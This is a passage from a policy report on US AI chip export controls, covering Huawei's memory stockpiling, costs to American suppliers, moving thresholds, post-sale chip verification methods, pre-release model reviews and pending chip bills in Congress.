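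The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, reached a similar figure using assumptions generous to Huawei. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output would still fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 4 and then 2, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Huawei itself planned to make only about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

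The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. SMIC can probably make enough processor dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and calculated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, and reports that far fewer of SMIC's dies work.

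### Buying before the rule

Chinese companies bought much of their foreign memory just before they lost access to it. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis figures for a stockpile of 13 million memory stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million of its stacks in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 restrictions and the date they took effect.

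The whole stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910C processors, so the last month's purchases would supply

1.6 million × 7/13 ≈ 860,000

One month's notice let Huawei stockpile enough memory to last about four years at the 200,000 chips a year that American officials expected it to make. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei would make chips faster than that and run out of memory by the end of 2025. It expected CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, to make only 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 processors.

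BIS had worried that buyers could use six months' notice to stockpile, but a month was enough for them to stockpile memory chips. Buyers sometimes stockpile without a formal announcement, as SiEn and Pensun did with chip-making tools.

Stockpiling also makes controls look more effective in trade figures than they are. Shipments rise before the rule and collapse after it, partly because buyers made their purchases early. The effect on AI models comes later, when the stockpile runs out or the chips become too old to compete. Anyone who judges a control by the next few model releases may be measuring the effect of chips the target bought the year before.

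### Why a small gap is weak evidence of failure

Measuring how much a control has achieved requires knowing how far behind Chinese developers would be without it, which nobody can observe. The controls account for all of Moonshot's three-month lag behind Anthropic if Moonshot would have matched Anthropic with unlimited chips, and for none of it if Moonshot would have been three months behind anyway.

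Amazon owns far more computing power than Moonshot, and no export control stops it from buying chips. Yet in December 2026 its Ergo model was about six months behind the best closed models, twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer's position evidently depends on talent, priorities and how much it chooses to spend on one model, as well as on chips.

A small gap can also result from chips the controls failed to stop, or stopped too late. Developers could still train on H800s and H20s they had bought legally. A White House official said in July that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models to build Kimi K3, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). If the official was right, Kimi K3 is evidence of poor enforcement and copying, but we can infer little from it about how well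 Moonshot would have done with the chips the rules allowed.

Benchmarks also test how well one copy of a model works, not how many copies its developer can run. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. A control that leaves a rival with a good model but too few chips to run many copies of it may still achieve much of what officials wanted, whether they fear mass surveillance or large numbers of automated hackers. Publishing the weights gets around part of this shortage because other companies can then run the model on their own chips.

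### Why a shortage is weak evidence of success

Chinese companies may have few chips for reasons other than US export controls. The Chinese government held up imports of the H200 after the United States had agreed to license it. China's six leading AI firms also together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without controls.

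Huawei's memory shortage is better evidence, because officials restricted one part and output then depended on how much of it Huawei had stored. The shortage shows that the December 2024 rule reduced the number of Chinese processors. It is harder to say how much that delayed Chinese AI models, since developers could replace some of the missing processors with smuggled or rented ones, or with H20s bought before April 2025.

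A shortage also gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. Huawei forecast $12 billion in AI chip revenue in a year when, according to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. That income can fund better chips later, so a control may work well for several years and still help create a competitor whose chips make it ineffective.

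### What controls cost American suppliers

Economists have better data on the companies that lose customers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had added to the Entity List or two related lists. It compares these suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

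In the 20 days after a listing, the average supplier's shares fell 2.5 per cent relative to what the market would predict, a loss of $857 million in market value. Across the 156 suppliers in the sample, that comes to about $130 billion. Revenue then fell by 8.6 per cent and employment by 6.6 per cent compared with similar companies. Banks also lent the suppliers less and charged them more. Investment did not fall significantly, so the authors think the companies made short-term cuts without giving up their long-term plans.

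Suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, though the law did not require it. Compared with similar companies, they ended these relationships 50 to 75 per cent more often and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. They may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods on to a listed one or be listed next. Such caution means that a control can block more trade than its legal scope suggests, at least for a while.

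The suppliers did not replace the lost customers within three years, either at home or in allied countries. This can be consistent with CSIS's argument that every chip Nvidia did not sell to China went to another buyer, because CSIS was describing one company that could not meet demand during an AI boom. The New York Fed study averages across many industries and uses share prices only up to 2022, so it is a better guide to what a listing costs an ordinary maker of electronic parts than to what the chip rules cost Nvidia. The $130 billion is investors' estimate of all future losses, not annual losses.

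Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower and more volatile returns, and that fund managers responded by selling shares in exporters to China.

Trade statistics give a less clear result. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues matched products under US export controls to detailed customs codes and compared American exports to China with exports elsewhere from 2017 to 2021. They found no evidence of the effect they had expected. The two studies can both be right, because this period ends before the October 2022 chip rules and because a listing stops sales to particular buyers, which may barely change the national total for a product.

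Whether controls are worthwhile depends on what a government wants. In the economic model of *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, the United States has no reason to impose controls if it cares only about consumption, but may have one if it also values national security. Crosignani and colleagues cite a model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could raise American welfare even in economic terms. Both results depend heavily on assumptions about how technology spreads between countries, which is also the hardest part to measure.

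### How the targeted companies adapted

Listed Chinese companies found new suppliers more easily than their American suppliers found new customers. Crosignani and colleagues report that these companies lost American suppliers but added Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. They suggest that state-owned firms may find such changes easier to coordinate.

The companies also seem to have bought more from their existing foreign suppliers. After the listing, revenues rose at non-American suppliers of listed Chinese firms, and the effect was stronger for suppliers in countries allied with the United States. Those suppliers probably made the closest substitutes for the American goods, and the paper gives ASML as an example. So when allies are slow to agree to controls on goods they also make, American companies lose sales and the controls deny the target little.

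Controls may also push Chinese companies to do more of their own research. Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei, which found that US export controls increased Chinese innovation aimed at reducing reliance on American technology. This supports part of Brookings' argument about DeepSeek, that scarcity encourages invention. But a company that finds a domestic supplier or develops a domestic design can still end up with a worse product. The supplier counts don't measure this difference in quality, which can be large. Huawei's AI chips, for example, remain years behind Nvidia's.

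## Can controls be designed to adapt before the next shock?

Officials made most of the changes described so far after a chip, a leak or a scandal exposed a gap. They could also write the response into a rule in advance, with thresholds that move, controls that expire on a set date or checks that continue after a sale. Governments have already tried several of these approaches, so there is some evidence about how they fail.

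### Thresholds that move

BIS has used 4,800 as its main threshold for a chip's total processing performance (TPP) since October 2022. The threshold is 30 per cent of the H100's TPP but only 13 per cent of the newer B200's, so it now covers chips much further behind the best.

BIS could instead tie the threshold to the best chip on sale. At 30 per cent of the B200's TPP, it would be

0.30 × 36,000 = 10,800

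and exporters could sell an A100 to China without a licence, but not an H100. The trouble is that American chips are improving faster than Chinese ones. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, quotes an estimate by Chris McGuire, the former State Department official. He put the best American chips at about five times the power of Huawei's best, rising to seventeen times by 2027. Under a 30 per cent rule, China could freely buy chips 1.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in the first case and about five times as powerful in the second. The controls would loosen most just when the American lead was growing.

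Thresholds for models age in two directions at once. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari cites a proposal to raise that to 10^26 and review it periodically, and notes that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, growth would use up the tenfold increase in

6 × log2(10) ≈ 20 months

Meanwhile, better methods keep lowering the computing power needed for any given ability. Estimates collected by Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. Take a model that needed 10^26 operations in January 2025, when BIS chose that threshold for model weights. Two years later, even at the slowest of those rates, an equally able model would need only

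10^26 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

A regulator who wants to cover only the leading models should raise the threshold over time, while one who wants to cover a particular dangerous ability should lower it. The EU law allows updates to the threshold but contains no formula for them.

A scheduled review forces officials to decide whether to change a rule but leaves the decision to them. If BIS had promised to review its October 2022 rule after six months, it could have acted about seven months sooner to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, takes this approach. According to congress.wiki's summary, the version introduced in December 2025 fixed the thresholds at that month's values and let Commerce update them on a set timeline. But buyers who know the schedule can stock up before a review, and Huawei's suppliers needed only a month's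 notice to ship it 7 million memory stacks.

### End uses and burdens of proof

A broad end-use clause sets no technical threshold for chip designers to stay under. If the October 2022 rule had required a licence for any chip that the seller knew would train large models for a Chinese company, Nvidia could not have avoided the requirement by slowing the A100's chip-to-chip link.

How well the clause works depends on how much the seller knows about the customer. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), BIS requires a seller to ask questions when it sees a "red flag", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business, and forbids it to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from discussing their plans. But Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they know that it intends to divert the chips.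 A small weapons project may also need too little computing power to attract attention.

A presumption against the buyer moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the buyer. BIS adopted such a presumption for chip factories in 2025, and an earlier rule of this kind might have stopped TSMC from making the dies that reached Huawei. BIS could do the same for finished chips by presuming that a new data-centre company in a high-risk country is buying for China until an auditor has confirmed its owners and premises. This would mostly burden honest start-ups, however, and a front company with convincing papers could still pass the audit.

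### Expiry dates and standing exemptions

An expiry date makes officials decide whether to keep a control. The AI Diffusion Rule had none, so it stayed in the regulations unenforced and left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. To prevent that uncertainty, an expiry clause would also have to specify which earlier rule takes effect again when the control expires.

Controls under temporary classifications such as 0Y521 can also lapse while they are still useful. An expiry date gives foreign governments something to bargain over. The return date of the suspended Affiliates Rule, for example, became part of the trade talks with Beijing.

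Standing exemptions address a different failure, in which people the government never meant to target suddenly lose access. A list of exempt countries for AI models, like the one in BIS's Russia rules, could have let British hospitals keep access in June 2026, provided Anthropic could identify them.

An exempt country can become a route for diversion, though, and governments left off the list resent it, as several did under the Diffusion Rule. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, says that Washington wants allies to build on American technology, but every ally it admits is another place from which the most powerful American systems could spread.

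### Checking chips after the sale

Most of these designs still depend on what happens to a chip after it leaves the seller. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year. They rate each check by how hard it would be for a state-backed buyer, a shell company or a professional smuggler to evade.

| Check | How it works | Rated effectiveness |
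|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Trace a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low |
| On-site inspection | Count the chips and compare serial numbers | High |
| Remote video inspection | Watch the racks through secure cameras | Medium |
| Guided video tour | Direct staff with a camera to particular racks | Medium |
| Random return request | Order the owner to hand in named chips at short notice | High |
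| Delay-based location | Time a chip's replies to servers in known places | High |
| Stricter customer checks | Investigate owners, directors and addresses before the sale | Medium |
| Audit of customer checks | Have an outsider confirm that the exporter did them | Medium |
| Line-of-business check | Compare the declared use with the customer's actual business | Low |
| Computing audit | Add up what a cloud company supplied to each customer | Medium |

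An on-site inspection begins with the company sending in its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will be present. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips, photograph them and file a report. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that the defendants put manufacturer's labels and serial numbers on dummy servers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to verify people's credentials and test that the machines run. BIS also lacks a good list to check against, because its records show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it still has.

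Random return requests avoid the trip. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register, which does not exist yet, and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Suppose the owner of a large fleet has secretly sent a tenth of it to China. The chance that 22 random requests all miss the diverted chips is

0.9^22 ≈ 0.10

so BIS would catch the owner nine times out of ten. The burden would be small. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that it replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year, and at that rate a data centre with 5,000 chips already swaps out 22 or so. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake or relabelled chip.

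The cheapest continuous check on a chip's location relies on the speed of light. Each advanced chip holds a secret key, which it uses to prove its identity when a "landmark" server sends it a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server. A reply from Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

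A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because an owner can add delay to hide where a chip is. Owners might also use fast private lines to make a chip seem closer to a server than it is, or take over a landmark server. The method gives no information while chips are in a crate or warehouse. Nvidia has been developing its own version, and on 30 November 2026 it said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

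The November 2026 rule on remote access made computing audits more relevant. An auditor would estimate each customer's computing use by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. A Chinese developer could still rent from several companies at once, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about customers, as banks do about fraud.

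They concede that most of their checks rely to some degree on documents or access provided by the company under suspicion, and that their ratings are untested judgements. They also stress that the checks detect violations but do not punish them.

### BIS's budget

S&P Global reported in July 2026 that BIS had asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Avellar and Grunewald put the whole bureau's request for the 2027 fiscal year at $450 million. They doubt that even this would be enough, and want private auditors accredited by BIS to do much of the work. No accreditation scheme exists yet, and if exporters chose and paid their own auditors, they could favour lenient ones.

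More money would not determine how BIS uses its powers. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga asked why the bureau had not acted on a letter that four committee chairmen had sent nine months earlier. The letter listed chip-making equipment and undersea cables among the sectors that needed attention.

### Reviewing models before release

For AI models, the government's main attempt to prepare is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, says Trump had rejected a stronger draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns.

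The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The agencies had to consult the White House and Commerce on both. The NSA's director uses the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners.

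Trump added that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. This does not limit Commerce's powers under other laws, and Lutnick soon used those powers.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He called the framework a "de facto" licensing system.

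Such a review probably would not have prevented the June shutdown. Anthropic says weeks of testing with the government had not prevented Amazon's jailbreak. Thirty days of government testing may catch a dangerous ability, but far more people look for weaknesses in safeguards once a model is public. A review would help more if it also settled what happens when someone finds a weakness.

### A legal power to halt a model

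Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, proposes rules for responding to a jailbreak, modelled on how security researchers report software flaws. The government would tell the developer about the jailbreak in confidence and give it a fixed period to repair its safeguards. If the repair failed, officials could block the specific behaviour or limit the model to vetted users before considering a full shutdown. The developer would receive written notice, a chance to respond and a right of appeal. Maldonado also wants a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, confidentiality for companies that report them and protection for legitimate researchers.

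The standard of evidence is the most important part. Before restricting an American closed model, officials would have to show that open-weight or foreign models did not already offer the same ability. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June letter would not have met that standard.

Maldonado allows an exception for a "credible risk of catastrophic harm", and any future dispute would probably be over whether it applies, since Sacks and Anthropic could not agree on how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. A statute could specify who decides such questions and how quickly, but a developer's right to respond is worth little if officials can invoke the exception at short notice. If they cannot, a dangerous model might stay online while the dispute continues. One compromise would be a shutdown order that expires after a few days unless a judge or an independent panel extends it.

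The power would also be limited to models that a company runs on its own servers. No procedure can recall open weights once they are published, so Maldonado would require any evaluation of them to happen before release.

### The chip bills before Congress

Congress has moved further on chips. Three bills would write some of these devices into law:

| Bill | Main effect | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and targets their remote access to chips abroad | Ban of at least 18 months; Congress gets 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
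| Chip Security Act | Makes Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Within a year of enactment |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of advanced ASML and Tokyo Electron machines in China | 150 days for partners to align their controls |

The one-year deadline comes from an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, and the other details come from Faisal. All three bills have had support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act 42 to 2 in January, according to American Compass, which backs the package. The committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March. By July the bills' sponsors expected to attach them to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

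Congress had left a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the previous year's defence bill, as USCBC's *2026 NDAA* notes. It would have made chipmakers serve American buyers first, and Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support. The Megaspeed scandal weakened that opposition. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three bills for inclusion shortly before opening a hearing with Jensen Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang acknowledged there that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. By 9 December the bills were in the House's final text, which Congress was expected to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

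The AI Overwatch Act would mostly make it harder for a president to loosen controls in a trade deal, since BIS already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China. The MATCH Act addresses how slowly allies respond. Its 150-day deadline is about half the time that Japan and the Netherlands took to follow the October 2022 rules, but still long enough for Chinese factories to place more orders. The Chip Security Act's one-year deadline also gives smugglers time to stock up, because chips exported before the requirement begins may never report their location.

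### Published triggers or discretion?

If a government publishes the conditions under which it will act, companies can plan products around them, allies can prepare matching rules, and every developer faces the same standard. Froman argues that without a law setting these conditions, companies are exposed to "the volatility of policymakers". Maldonado adds that companies will report fewer weaknesses if they lose their products as a result.

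Published triggers also bind officials, which may be their greatest advantage. If a rule had required Commerce to decide within a fixed time after an inspection, its delay over Megaspeed would have been harder to hide.

Supporters of discretion can point to how well companies design products to stay within published limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. An official with discretion can block a product in a day, without first defining its whole class. Uncertainty also makes sellers cautious, which may be why American suppliers dropped Chinese customers that BIS had never listed.

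Part of this conflict comes from treating stockpiling and design workarounds as one problem. Buyers stock up early because they know when a rule will change, while designers work around a rule because they know its exact threshold. A government can publish who decides, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal without announcing the date or the threshold. It would still have to publish thresholds for ordinary trade, since an exporter cannot check a shipment against a secret one. Where thresholds are public, discretion is most useful as a backstop. BIS could send letters that stop exports of a product built just under the threshold, and these would lapse unless it issued a general rule within a few months.

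### Do the powers weaken with time?

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments cannot wait indefinitely to make these choices. He looks beyond export controls to whether major governments could still halt or slow AI development if they came to think it too dangerous, and concludes that several trends are eroding their ability to do so. Chips are spreading to more owners, better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and distributed training lets developers use chips at many small sites. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted.

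Some of these changes are reversible, such as companies' political influence, but he rates the release of a dangerous model and progress in algorithms as almost impossible to undo. Nobody knows when changes become irreversible, so he recommends acting before the evidence is clear. He would track existing chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, and sell small customers remote access instead of hardware. He also wants future chips to work only if they can prove their location.

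According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the first part of enforcement to fail is finding chips that have already disappeared. This is much harder than following new chips from the few factories that make them, which inspectors can do even if a violation comes to need fewer chips. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. BIS's limit for Chinese customers abroad is less than a tenth of that size.

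The weakness of Barnett's argument is that, if nobody can see the threshold, it supports a stricter control at any moment. Strict controls also have drawbacks, such as driving customers to models Washington cannot control. The argument is most convincing for measures that are easy to add now but difficult to add later, such as location reporting. Chips that measure their own computing would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use, so a programme begun in early 2027 would get there between mid-2032 and 2035.
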